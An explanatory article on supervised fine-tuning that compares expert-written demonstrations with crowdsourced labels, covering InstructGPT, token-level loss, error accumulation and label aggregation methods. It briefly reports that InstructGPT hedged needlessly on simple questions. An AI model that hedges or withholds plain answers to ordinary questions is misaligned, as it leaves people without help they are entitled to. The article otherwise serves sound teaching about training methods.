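# Supervised fine-tuning of language models on expert-written data, compared with crowdsourced annotation

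## What is supervised fine-tuning, and how does a demonstration differ from a label?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a stage in training a language model. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text, give it prompts paired with the answers it should produce, and adjust it to make such answers more likely. An answer written out in full for this purpose is called a demonstration. Some demonstrations come from specialists, such as physicians or programmers, some from people with no special training, and many now come from other models.

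A label, an older kind of training data, is a short judgement chosen from a fixed set, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Developers often buy labels from crowd workers, people who take small paid tasks on an open online platform after light vetting. An expert's written answer costs far more than a crowd worker's label, and whether it is worth the extra money depends partly on what each kind of data can teach a model.

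### What a base model does with a question

A base model is a language model that has been trained only to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, and has not yet been fine-tuned. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

This procedure treats a request like any other text. On the web, an answer may follow a question, but so may another question, as in an exam paper or a survey. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes several examples from GPT-3, a base model built by OpenAI. When given a short program and asked what one of its lists was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, A to D. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels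 in time to ancient Greece, it wrote three more story assignments. Jan Leike, who then headed alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage".

Newer base models do the same. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, asked three of them for a creative solution to the troubles of Clara, a student with a part-time job and a heavy course load. Llama 3.1 replied with another question about how Clara could decide what to do. Gemma 3 added grading rules, with partial credit for good ideas. The models often returned an empty reply when a coding prompt ended with the marker that closes a code block, probably because that marker often ends a document in the training text. Fine-tuned models sometimes fail in the opposite way.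 When given an unfinished sentence to continue, they commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted.

Language models can often answer questions before SFT. GPT-3 answered the question about the program properly about half the time. SFT makes such answers more likely by minimizing a loss function that measures how improbable each token of a demonstration is under the model. It also teaches a format. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that gives each stretch of text a role, such as user or assistant. Training on thousands of examples in this pattern gives the model a clear cue for where a question ends and its answer begins.

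### The usual order of training

SFT is normally the first stage after base training. Preference comparisons usually follow, in which a judge compares two or more answers to the same prompt and says which is better. Developers can use these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer the judge would prefer. They can also train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization (DPO). The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training pushes it towards those that score well. The score may come from a reward model or, for mathematics and code, from a program that checks the result.

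Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, followed this order to train an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, and the reasoning version improved at each stage. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, writes that SFT teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and reinforcement learning against a checking program teaches judgement. This is a useful first approximation, though SFT can also introduce behaviour that goes well beyond form.

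Developers vary this order. Ettinger and colleagues also trained a variant by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model, without SFT. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes training a separate specialist model for each field, such as mathematics or coding, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning, and then merging the specialists into one model. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers rarely go through the stages only once in production, because they keep updating the preference data and the reward models.

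The terms "base model" and "preference" have also become looser since 2022. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately mixed instructions and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so their base model had already been trained on question-and-answer text before SFT began. A preference comparison, meanwhile, need not involve a person. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) counts 125,000 pairs in the Olmo 3 preference data in which a large model wrote the "preferred" answer and a much smaller one wrote the "rejected" answer. These labels are based on the assumption that the larger model writes better. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek credits essentially all of that model's gains in these later stages to machine-made tasks, data and practice environments. These sources are now alternatives to human demonstrations,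 as crowd labels are.

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts methods by where the training text comes from. Text supplied from outside, as in SFT, can expose a model to behaviour it would not yet reliably produce. Training on the model's own newly generated answers adjusts what the model already does, including its mistakes. This difference is a large part of the case for demonstrations, whoever writes them.

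### One prompt, three kinds of data

Ouyang and colleagues published a prompt containing a recipe for stuffed zucchini and a request for a shopping list. They also published a contractor's demonstration and the outputs of GPT-3 and their fine-tuned model, InstructGPT. The label and comparison below are illustrations in the style of the forms their contractors filled in.

| Kind of data | What the person sees | What the person produces |
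|---|---|---|
| Label | The prompt and GPT-3's output, an instruction to bake the dish for 20 to 25 minutes | "Fails to follow the instruction: yes" |
| Preference comparison | The same, plus InstructGPT's output, a baking instruction followed by a list of ingredients with amounts | "InstructGPT's output is better" |
| Demonstration | The prompt alone | "zucchini, beef, onion, mushroom, peppers, cheese, ketchup, salt, pepper" |

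The label marks one output as a failure but does not show what a good one would look like. InstructGPT's answer wins the comparison because the alternative is worse, even though it kept a baking step that nobody had asked for and made up quantities that the recipe does not give, including eight zucchini and a pound of beef. Only the demonstration contains a usable shopping list.

A demonstration shows only one good answer, and training on it can penalise others that are just as good, such as the same shopping list sorted by supermarket aisle. The training organisation BlueDot Impact makes this point in its introduction to SFT, and adds that demonstrations show a model what to do but not what to avoid. Comparisons also show the model which answers are worse. They are quick to collect in bulk, since a person who ranks nine answers to one prompt produces 36 pairwise comparisons.

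Labels and demonstrations are less distinct than the table suggests. Adding the instruction "Is this review positive or negative?" before a film review turns the original label "positive" into a one-word demonstration. Large training sets have been built from such conversions, and the InstructGPT study includes two of them.

### Four differences inside "expert versus crowd"

People who compare expert data with crowd data usually have several differences in mind. The worker may be a domain expert, meaning someone with professional training or experience in the subject, or a member of the public. That person may produce a label, a comparison or a demonstration. Several people may judge the same item independently, a senior reviewer may read each answer, a program may run the code, or nobody may check the work. The time taken ranges from a few seconds for a click to hours for a worked solution.

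Experts and crowd workers can each produce either demonstrations or labels. A cardiologist who marks 500 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe is producing labels, while a crowd worker who writes three paragraphs on how to pack for a house move is producing a demonstration, perhaps a good one. Suppose a developer finds that reviewed answers that physicians spent an hour each writing train a better model than labels that anonymous workers clicked in ten seconds. The physicians' knowledge might explain the difference, but so might the longer format, the review or the extra time. To find out, the developer would have to change one of these factors and keep the other three the same, and few comparisons do this.

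Vetted contractors fall between crowd workers and domain experts. A developer selects them with a test and trains them for a project, but they don't need to know the subject in depth. Much of the data described as expert data comes from such contractors, including the fine-tuning data for InstructGPT.

### The InstructGPT study of 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tried to make GPT-3 follow the instructions that customers typed into OpenAI's paid service. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. A screening test measured how closely candidates agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank model outputs, and how well they wrote answers to a few delicate prompts. Candidates also said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge offensive speech. The researchers looked for roughly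 75% agreement and a writing score of 6 out of 7. They then trained the contractors, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions in a shared chat room.

The SFT set had about 13,000 training prompts, each with a demonstration. Contractors wrote nearly nine in ten of the prompts, and customers supplied the rest. The contractors did less writing than these figures suggest, because they often wrote one instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers then built several training items from it by drawing different sets of examples. The demonstrations were also short, with a median length of 18 tokens for contractors' prompts and 39 for customers' prompts.

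The researchers trained the model on these demonstrations for 16 passes. After the first pass, it got worse at predicting demonstrations held back from training, but people's ratings of its answers kept improving. The contractors then ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model. They produced InstructGPT through reinforcement learning against that reward model, using another 31,000 prompts that needed no human answers.

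Contractors who judged the same answers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. This is respectable for work of this kind, since OpenAI researchers in an earlier study of summaries agreed 73% of the time. A second group of contractors, hired from the same suppliers without the screening test, agreed slightly more often, at 77.3%. Screening evidently did not raise agreement, though its main purpose was to find people alert to sensitive content. Ouyang and colleagues paid for only one judgement on most comparisons to save money, so they had no second judgement to compare it with.

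The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, and to GPT-3 with a carefully built prompt in 71%. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to GPT-3 with 175 billion. The unscreened group had similar preferences. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It showed no improvement on tests of social bias, and it tended to hedge on simple questions. The researchers suspected it hedged because they had told contractors to reward humility about what one knows.

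These results come from the whole sequence of training. The model trained with SFT alone ranked above GPT-3 with a good prompt and below InstructGPT, which beat the SFT model in 73.4% of comparisons. SFT used about a seven-hundredth of the computing that had gone into GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the whole procedure as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had.

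The study also includes an early test of written demonstrations against converted datasets. FLAN and T0, two collections from other research groups, take public datasets for tasks such as classification, question answering and translation and add a plain-language instruction before each item. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. These models beat plain GPT-3 and roughly matched GPT-3 with a good prompt, but did worse than the SFT model, which was trained on 13,000 prompts. Against the SFT model, the FLAN version won 29.8% of the time and the T0 version 26.8%. More data of the same kind would probably not have closed the gap, because the FLAN model's scores levelled off after about 400,000 examples.

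Ouyang and colleagues offered two explanations. The first is that public datasets favour tasks a computer can score, such as classification and question answering. These made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The second is that the datasets lack variety, because it is hard to collect inputs as diverse as those real users type.

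Both explanations concern the prompts, which confound the comparison. The test used customers' prompts. The SFT set also included customers' prompts, though from different customers, and some that contractors based on the uses people described when they applied for access. The demonstrations therefore matched the test, unlike the public datasets. The SFT model's result on DROP, a public test of reasoning about short passages, fits this reading. It scored 15.8, compared with 27.5 for plain GPT-3, when the prompt held no worked examples. The study is good evidence that training data should resemble the intended use, but it doesn't show whether a full written answer teaches more than a short label when both respond to the same prompts.

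Calling a text a demonstration doesn't mean an expert wrote it. BlueDot Impact calls the contractors highly educated, and 17 of the 19 who answered a survey had a university degree. But the screening test did not cover knowledge of any subject, and the researchers generally told contractors to skip evaluations that required expertise they lacked. One of the five demonstrations printed in the paper changes the source article's figure of 866,000 jobless claims to 860,000. Another attributes chest tightness under stress to the vagus nerve speeding up the heart and halting digestion, when the nerve actually slows the heart and promotes digestion. A careful reviewer could have caught the wrong number, but one who knew no physiology would miss the mistake about the nerve.

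## How does training on a written answer change the model?

SFT treats the contractor's false statement about the vagus nerve exactly like the true sentences around it. The loss depends only on the probability the model assigned to each token, not on whether a statement is true or who wrote it. An expert can influence the model only through the tokens in the demonstration, and some of those tokens affect it much more than others.

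### One training step

Suppose a user asks how to stop rice from sticking, and a cook writes the demonstration answer "Rinse the rice twice". The software uses the chat template to combine the question and answer into one sequence, and the model predicts each token from the ones before it. To predict "twice", the model receives the question and the cook's words "Rinse the rice", even if it would have started its own answer differently. Researchers call this teacher forcing.

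Training scores only the answer tokens. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), the software finds where the answer begins and gives every earlier position the value −100, which makes the loss function skip it. The model still uses the question as context but isn't trained to write questions. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) calls this exclusion common in SFT. Practice differs when a conversation contains several answers. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says the developers scored all of them when training the ordinary version of the model, but only the last one when training the reasoning version.

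The loss for one answer is:

L = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, T is the number of tokens in the answer, and yₜ is the token at position t. The vertical bar means "given", so p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to the writer's next token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Σₜ is the sum over positions 1 to T, and log is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a probability is zero when the probability is 1 and negative otherwise, so the minus sign makes the loss positive unless the prediction is perfect, when it is zero.

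If each word of the cook's answer is one token, the calculation might look like this:

| Token | Probability | Loss | Upward push on its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinse | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| the | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.8 |
| rice | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| twice | 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.9 |

The mean loss is 1.21. The last column shows which tokens affect the model most. The model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* that the slope of the loss with respect to the demonstrated token's score is p − 1, where p is that token's probability. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. "Twice", the least expected word, gets an increase four and a half times as large as "rice" does.

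Training pushes down the score of every other token in proportion to that token's probability. Suppose the model gave probability to only three words for the last position: "first" at 60%, "well" at 30% and "twice", the word in the written answer, at 10%. Moving each score by a tenth of its push would raise "twice" to 11.3% and lower "first" to 58.5%. "Rinse the rice first" is also good advice, but "first" gets the largest downward push because it had the highest probability.

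Training changes these scores indirectly, through the model's parameters, also called weights. The software works backwards through the network to find how each weight affected the loss, averages the results over many answers and adjusts all the weights slightly. Because the model uses the same weights for every text, this step may also make "twice" a little likelier in other recipes. If the average runs over all answer tokens together, as in Li and colleagues' formula, a 400-token answer counts twenty times as much as a 20-token one.

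The learning rate controls the size of each step. For LLM-jp-4, it rose to a peak of 0.00004 and then fell to zero. The developers made two passes over about 5.4 billion tokens, or roughly 2,600 steps. Mellum2's developers made three passes with a peak learning rate of 0.00003, a tenth of the peak in base training. InstructGPT's developers made 16 passes, but over a much smaller dataset. Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small set of added ones, a method called LoRA. *LoRA Without Regret*, a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, found that LoRA works as well as full training on small and medium SFT datasets, with a learning rate about ten times higher than full training uses.

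### Useful surprises and replaceable wording

Correcting the model strongly on unexpected tokens helps when the writer has knowledge the model lacks. For example, a pharmacist may warn about a drug interaction to which the model gave almost no probability, and the warning will produce some of the largest corrections in the answer. But Li and colleagues point out that a token can also be unlikely because the writer made a mistake, or because the model already had a good alternative and the writer phrased it differently. Ordinary SFT corrects the model just as strongly in these cases.

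In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to find out which case is more common. They had another model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort the tokens of reference answers into essential reasoning and replaceable wording. They checked how likely each token was under Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model. The essential tokens mostly had high probabilities, and most of the unlikely tokens were replaceable wording. When they fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 examples and skipped the unlikely tokens, its average score on five tests was 52.3%, compared with 41.4% after ordinary SFT.

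More than half of that gain came from a single test of school mathematics, on which ordinary SFT had cut the base model's score from 82.5% to 55.4%. Skipping unlikely tokens prevented this damage. The benefit was much smaller for other models. The average for Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose only from 26.7% to 27.0%. The method also has a drawback for expert data, since it would skip the pharmacist's warning along with the odd phrasing. It is better suited to tasks the base model can already do fairly well, such as school mathematics, than to subjects the model knows little about.

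### How much information an answer carries

The loss also gives a rough way to compare a written answer with a label. A choice among four labels carries at most 2 bits of information on average, and less if the model can already guess the answer. A ranking of nine answers, like those the InstructGPT contractors made, carries at most about 18.5 bits, because there are 362,880 possible orders. The 36 pairwise comparisons it yields are largely redundant.

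A written answer has a target at every token. If a 200-token answer has an average loss of one nat (about 1.44 bits) per token, it carries about 289 bits, over a hundred times as much as the label. Reinforcement learning usually gives the model one score for a whole answer. Thinking Machines estimates that when answers run to thousands of tokens, this supplies about a thousandth as much information per token as supervised training. Its *On-Policy Distillation* gives the example of a model that answers "21" to a mathematics problem and learns that this is wrong, but not which step of its working caused the error.

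These figures measure how unexpected the text is, not how useful it is. Suppose a physician writes 200 tokens on whether a patient with chest pain should go to hospital tonight. The decision carries about one bit of information, which a label could record. Some of the remaining bits reflect medical reasoning that no label would contain. Many others reflect whether the physician used bullet points or paragraphs, how the sentences are ordered, and whether the answer opens with sympathy.

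SFT teaches this style along with the medical content because the loss doesn't distinguish between them. Style is probably easier to learn because it is repeated. A particular fact may appear in only one demonstration, while a habit such as restating the question may appear in thousands, all of which push the weights in a similar direction. According to Thinking Machines, a model trained on a stronger model's answers can pick up that model's style and confidence without matching its accuracy. The same could happen with expert-written answers, because a model can learn the experts' assured tone from any of them, while the facts differ from one answer to the next.

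### What happens to mistakes

Suppose ten writers answer the same medical question, and seven give the correct dose while three give the same wrong one. Let q be the probability that the model assigns to the wrong dose, and 1 − q the probability that it assigns to the correct one. The average loss on the dose is −0.7 log(1 − q) − 0.3 log q. This is 0.76 at q = 0.1 and 1.39 at q = 0.01. The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when q = 0.3, the share of writers who made the mistake. Reducing q below 0.3 would therefore improve the model's advice but increase its loss.

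The effect on users depends on how the software chooses tokens. If it samples according to the probabilities, about three answers in ten will contain the wrong dose. If it always picks the most likely token, every answer will contain the right dose. But if six of the ten writers had made the mistake, this second method would give the wrong dose every time.

SFT moves a real model's probabilities toward the writers' shares, though they won't match exactly. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, fine-tuned a version of Qwen3-4B that had already been through reinforcement learning. On seven tasks, the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy fell from 0.163 to 0.034. Reinforcement learning and DPO on the same data made its confidence less reliable. The researchers measured confidence on short outputs, such as a category or a yes-or-no judgement of the model's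 own answer, so the result may not apply to each word of a long explanation.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) proved for an idealised case that a model perfectly fitted to data from many imperfect experts reproduces the average of their behaviour. With ordinary sampling, the model therefore can't beat the best expert. It can if sampling favours the most likely choices, because this works like a majority vote and removes mistakes that only a few experts make.

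Researchers tested the idea by training small models on records of online chess games. Two models, one trained on players rated up to 1000 and the other on players rated up to 1300, reached about 1500 when they nearly always played the most likely move. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass those players, and the researchers link this to a lack of variety in its data. The gain depends on the experts making different mistakes. Physicians who learned the same outdated rule will tend to make the same mistake, and no way of choosing tokens can then recover the right answer.

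The share of flawed data that harms a model varies widely. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became sharply less accurate and less safe when only 10% of its fine-tuning data was wrong. In *Shape of Thought* (2025), a small Gemma model gained about as much from a set of model-written mathematics solutions, 25% of them badly flawed, as from correct solutions written by people. Its accuracy fell steadily as the flawed share rose from there to 100%. The models' starting points may explain much of the difference. GPT-4o had near-perfect scores before fine-tuning, so they could fall much further than they could rise, while the small model could still learn useful steps from the sound solutions.

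### Fitting everything the writers did

The dose example also shows why SFT spreads probability over all the behaviour in the data. When the model gave the wrong dose a probability of 0.01, its loss was 0.78 higher than the minimum. This excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from those in the data. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) proves that SFT minimises the "forward" KL divergence, which grows without limit as the model's probability for anything the writers did approaches zero. Keeping some probability on everything the writers did, including their bad habits, avoids these large losses. Sun (2024), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calls this behaviour "mass-covering".

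If half the writers use bullet points and half use paragraphs, a well-fitted model will use each about half the time. Each token depends on the text before it, so an answer that begins as a list will usually continue as one. The model will likewise imitate careless writers some of the time, even if most of the writers are careful.

Some other training methods minimise the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the model's own outputs instead of the writers'. A model can keep this divergence low by producing only one kind of good answer. This helps explain why later training on the model's own answers can improve on SFT, even when the demonstrations are good.

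Training on several answers to each prompt doesn't reliably help, even though it shows the model that more than one answer is acceptable. When Liu and colleagues used three reference answers instead of one, scores rose slightly on some reasoning tests but fell from 34.1% to 33.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. The researchers suspect that the different answers pulled the weights in conflicting directions.

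### Why errors can build up

SFT is a form of imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from records of what an expert did. In behaviour cloning, the simplest method, the system learns to predict the expert's next action in each recorded situation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that next-token training fits this description, with the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action.

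In behaviour cloning, the model always continues the expert's text during training, but in use it continues its own, which may contain a mistake that no expert made. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. The demonstrations don't show what to do after such a mistake, so a second one becomes more likely, and the text can drift further from the training data. Thinking Machines compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose excellent moves come in positions that a beginner will rarely reach.

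Even a small error rate per step can make a long answer likely to fail. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the result, it completes t steps correctly with probability p to the power t. Its chance of completing 100 steps is 37% at 99% accuracy per step and 90% at 99.9%. This calculation assumes that accuracy stays the same and that the model never corrects itself.

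In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the first assumption. In each turn, a model had to look up a given word's number in a list and add it to a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns it had the total right less than half the time. The researchers then edited the conversation so that the model's earlier answers contained more or fewer errors. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. But accuracy fell further as they added errors, and larger models were affected at least as much.

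This is good evidence that models go wrong more often after their own mistakes, but it doesn't show how much of the problem comes from SFT. Base training also uses teacher forcing, and many of the tested models had been through other training stages too. Researchers have long disagreed about how much exposure bias matters in practice. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) describes that dispute and finds that errors accumulate in models trained with teacher forcing.

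Confidence doesn't reliably protect a model from the influence of earlier errors either. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that some models failed on problems they normally solved when wrong answers were placed earlier in the conversation. For Gemma 2 9B, the usual success rate on a problem barely predicted the rate after five errors. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two rates remained strongly linked, at least after two errors.

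Sinha and colleagues found that earlier mistakes in the running-total task did not affect recent models that write out their reasoning before answering. Such models have usually had reinforcement learning, which trains them on text they produced themselves. Zhao and colleagues note in their survey that SFT on outside text does not directly correct mistakes that appear only in the model's own writing.

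Demonstrations can fill part of this gap if they show someone recovering from an error. An expert's finished answer usually doesn't, because the expert has removed the false starts. A mathematician could leave in a step that produces a negative length, then point out that this is impossible and fix the equation. Ordinary SFT would make both the wrong step and the correction more likely. A developer could avoid reinforcing the error by leaving the wrong step unscored, as the software already does with the prompt.

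## How are crowdsourced labels made reliable?

Most methods of making crowdsourced labels reliable depend on collecting several labels for the same item and comparing them. Labels are cheap enough for developers to do this, which makes mistakes easier to catch than in written demonstrations, where a mistake usually remains until somebody rereads the answer.

### From instructions to a final label

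A developer who wants 10,000 online comments labelled "toxic" or "not toxic" can post the job on a crowdsourcing platform. For years the best-known platform was Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005 and once had more than 500,000 registered workers. Kauffman (2026), who relied on it as a full-time job, writes in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* that the work was typically underpaid. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would close the service on 30 September. Prolific, which recruits people mainly for research studies, is a common alternative.

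The developer writes short instructions that define "toxic" and give an example of each label. The developer may require workers to pass a qualification test, or admit only people whose earlier work was nearly always accepted. Several workers then label each comment without seeing one another's answers. Some comments are test questions whose answers the developer already knows, and workers who miss too many lose access to the job. Finally, the developer combines the labels for each comment into one, a step known as aggregation.

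Test questions screen workers reliably only if their answer key is correct. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, asked Mechanical Turk workers which meaning of "president" a passage used. In one passage about the Egyptian president, experts had labeled the word as meaning the head of a company, and nine of the ten workers correctly disagreed. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, rechecked samples from four published datasets and found that between 6% and 21% of the labels were wrong. A developer who takes test questions from an existing dataset may therefore turn away careful workers.

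### When a majority beats its members

The simplest way to combine several workers' labels is a majority vote. Suppose three workers are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With five workers, this rises to 94.2%.

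Snow and colleagues provided early evidence that averaging several workers' ratings makes them more reliable. Workers rated 100 news headlines from 0 to 100 for each of six emotions, and also rated how positive or negative each headline was. A single worker agreed with a group of experts less closely than another expert did, but the average of four workers' ratings agreed as closely. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise took nine, and even ten workers could not match an expert on fear. All 7,000 ratings cost two dollars. This result does not show whether the workers' labels train an equally good model.

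Voting helps little when workers are barely better than chance. If three workers are each right 52% of the time, their majority vote is right 53% of the time. Nahum and colleagues came close to this when they had lightly vetted Mechanical Turk workers judge whether a text was consistent with its source. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, the workers scored 0.07, even after the researchers had rejected clearly invalid work. Two of the researchers, acting as experts, scored 0.49 on a harder set of examples and 0.85 after discussing their differences. The second score partly reflects persuasion, since they were no longer judging independently.

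Shared misunderstandings limit the accuracy of majority voting, even when the workers are good. Suppose the instructions don't say whether a quoted insult counts as toxic, so every worker gets the same 10% of comments wrong. On the other comments, each worker is right eight times in nine, which makes individual accuracy 80% overall. A majority vote of three workers is then right 86.9% of the time, and even a thousand workers would not raise that above 90%.

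In Hartmann (2026), *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, annotators read Reddit comments and decided whether "they" meant a group, nobody in particular or one specific person. The instructions put "everyone" and "no one" in the group category, but many annotators chose "nobody in particular". They may have been following another instruction, which put statements about all members of a class under "nobody in particular".

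This misreading affected only three items, but annotators shared mistakes on other items too. The 48 people whose votes Hartmann combined were individually right about 70% of the time, and their majority vote was right 86.2% of the time. If ten such people made independent mistakes, spread evenly over the two wrong categories, their most common answer would be right about 97% of the time. Much of the shortfall probably comes from comments that many people found difficult.

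### Weighting workers by their record

A majority vote gives careless and careful workers equal weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each worker is, even when nobody knows the correct labels. For each worker, it estimates a confusion matrix, which is a table of how often the worker chooses each label when a given label is correct.

The calculation can start by treating each item's majority label as the correct answer and using these answers to fill in every worker's table. It then uses the tables to work out how probable each label is for each item, which changes some of the answers. It updates the tables to fit the new answers and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

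The tables determine how much weight each worker's vote gets. When two labels are equally common and a worker has the same accuracy, a, on both, the worker's vote has a weight of log(a / (1 − a)). A worker who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, while one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41, so one vote from the first outweighs five from workers like the second. A worker who guesses at random has a weight of zero. A worker who is usually wrong has a negative weight, so their "toxic" label counts as evidence for "not toxic".

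The full table also captures bias. Suppose a strict worker marks 95% of toxic comments as toxic, but also 40% of harmless ones. A "toxic" label from this worker is weak evidence, because toxic comments get it only 2.4 times as often as harmless ones. A "not toxic" label is strong evidence, because harmless comments get it 12 times as often as toxic ones.

Snow and colleagues used the same kind of weighting but estimated the tables from a small set of expert labels. This improved accuracy over a simple majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points for judging whether one sentence followed from another, and by 3.4 points for judging which of two events came first. Without expert labels, the Dawid–Skene method needs several labels per item and a first guess that is mostly right. If most workers are unreliable, it can give more weight to the wrong ones.

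### Learning reliability during training

A developer who uses the Dawid–Skene method settles on one label per item before training begins. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, instead estimate each worker's reliability while the language model is being fine-tuned. Their method treats a worker's label as a mixture of the model's own prediction and a random guess:

P(label) = b × p + (1 − b)/K

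Here p is the probability the model gives to the worker's label, K is the number of possible labels, and b is the worker's reliability, from 0 to 1. Reliability is not quite the same as accuracy, because even a worker with b = 0 is sometimes right by chance.

Suppose a worker chooses one of two labels, and the model gives that label a probability p of 20%. Ordinary SFT would raise the label's score by 1 − p, or 0.8. REALM multiplies this increase by the share of P(label) that comes from b × p, the first part of the formula.

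| | Reliable worker, b = 0.9 | Unreliable worker, b = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| b × p | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| (1 − b)/K | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| P(label) | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Share from b × p | 78% | 4% |
| Push on the label's score | 0.63 | 0.034 |

The reliable worker's label affects the model about 18 times as much as the unreliable worker's, because REALM treats the unreliable worker's surprising label as a probable guess and gives it almost no weight.

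The software learns b by the same process that adjusts the model's weights. A worker's b rises when the model gives their label a probability above 1/K, and falls when the probability is lower. This is circular, because the model used to rate the workers is trained on their labels. It can still work because reliable labels, unlike random ones, follow patterns in the text that a model can learn. But b has to change quickly, before the model learns the wrong labels. On one dataset of questions about everyday physical tasks, accuracy was 41% when b changed too slowly to prevent this and 66% when it changed faster.

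Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on real crowd labels for personal attacks and toxicity in Wikipedia discussions, and for positive or negative sentiment in sentences from film reviews. Across these three datasets, REALM beat the strongest alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The average gain was 4.2 points when each item had only one label, which ruled out voting and the Dawid–Skene method, and 1.6 points when the model could use all the labels. On toxicity, a majority vote did worse than training on every label.

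The researchers also simulated a crowd in which one worker was right 90% of the time and two were right 10% of the time. On a set of four-choice science questions, the model trained on Dawid–Skene labels scored 19%, compared with 45% for ordinary training on all the labels and 57% for REALM. This is a harsh test because two of the three workers did worse than random guessing, which would be right 25% of the time.

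The real crowds were also unusual because, for the two Wikipedia datasets, the researchers kept only the 150 workers who agreed most with the correct labels and the 150 who agreed least. REALM would probably help less with an ordinary crowd, which has more workers between these extremes. It made almost no difference on a fourth dataset, for which trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions. The largest model tested had only 780 million parameters, and a bigger one might resist some labelling errors without REALM. REALM also has trouble separating good workers from bad ones when there are only two labels.

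### Why two essays cannot be averaged

None of these methods transfers directly to written demonstrations. A vote requires people to give identical answers, and two people who each write 200 tokens almost never do. A developer can't average two good essays either. If one writer attributes the First World War to military alliances and another to domestic politics, a blend of their sentences would make neither argument properly. REALM doesn't transfer directly because 1/K describes a random choice from a fixed list of labels, and no such list exists for essays.

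A developer can still ask people to vote on finished essays, for example on which is better or whether each is accurate. Voting selects an essay without correcting it, so if the winning essay contains a wrong date, the model will train on that date unless somebody edits it.

Short facts inside a longer answer are a partial exception. If ten physicians write about the same drug, a developer can extract the dose from each answer and compare the doses. But the developer has to know which facts to compare, and if only one writer makes a claim, the other answers can't be used to check it. The InstructGPT contractor's mistake about the vagus nerve could easily have been such a claim.

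### Disagreement that is not error

Majority voting treats every minority answer as a mistake. If six of ten people find a joke offensive, training on the majority label pushes the model towards certainty that the joke is offensive. Training on all ten labels pushes it towards 60% instead, as in the earlier example of the wrong dose. The minority share in that example was an error rate, but the 60% is useful information about how people react to the joke.

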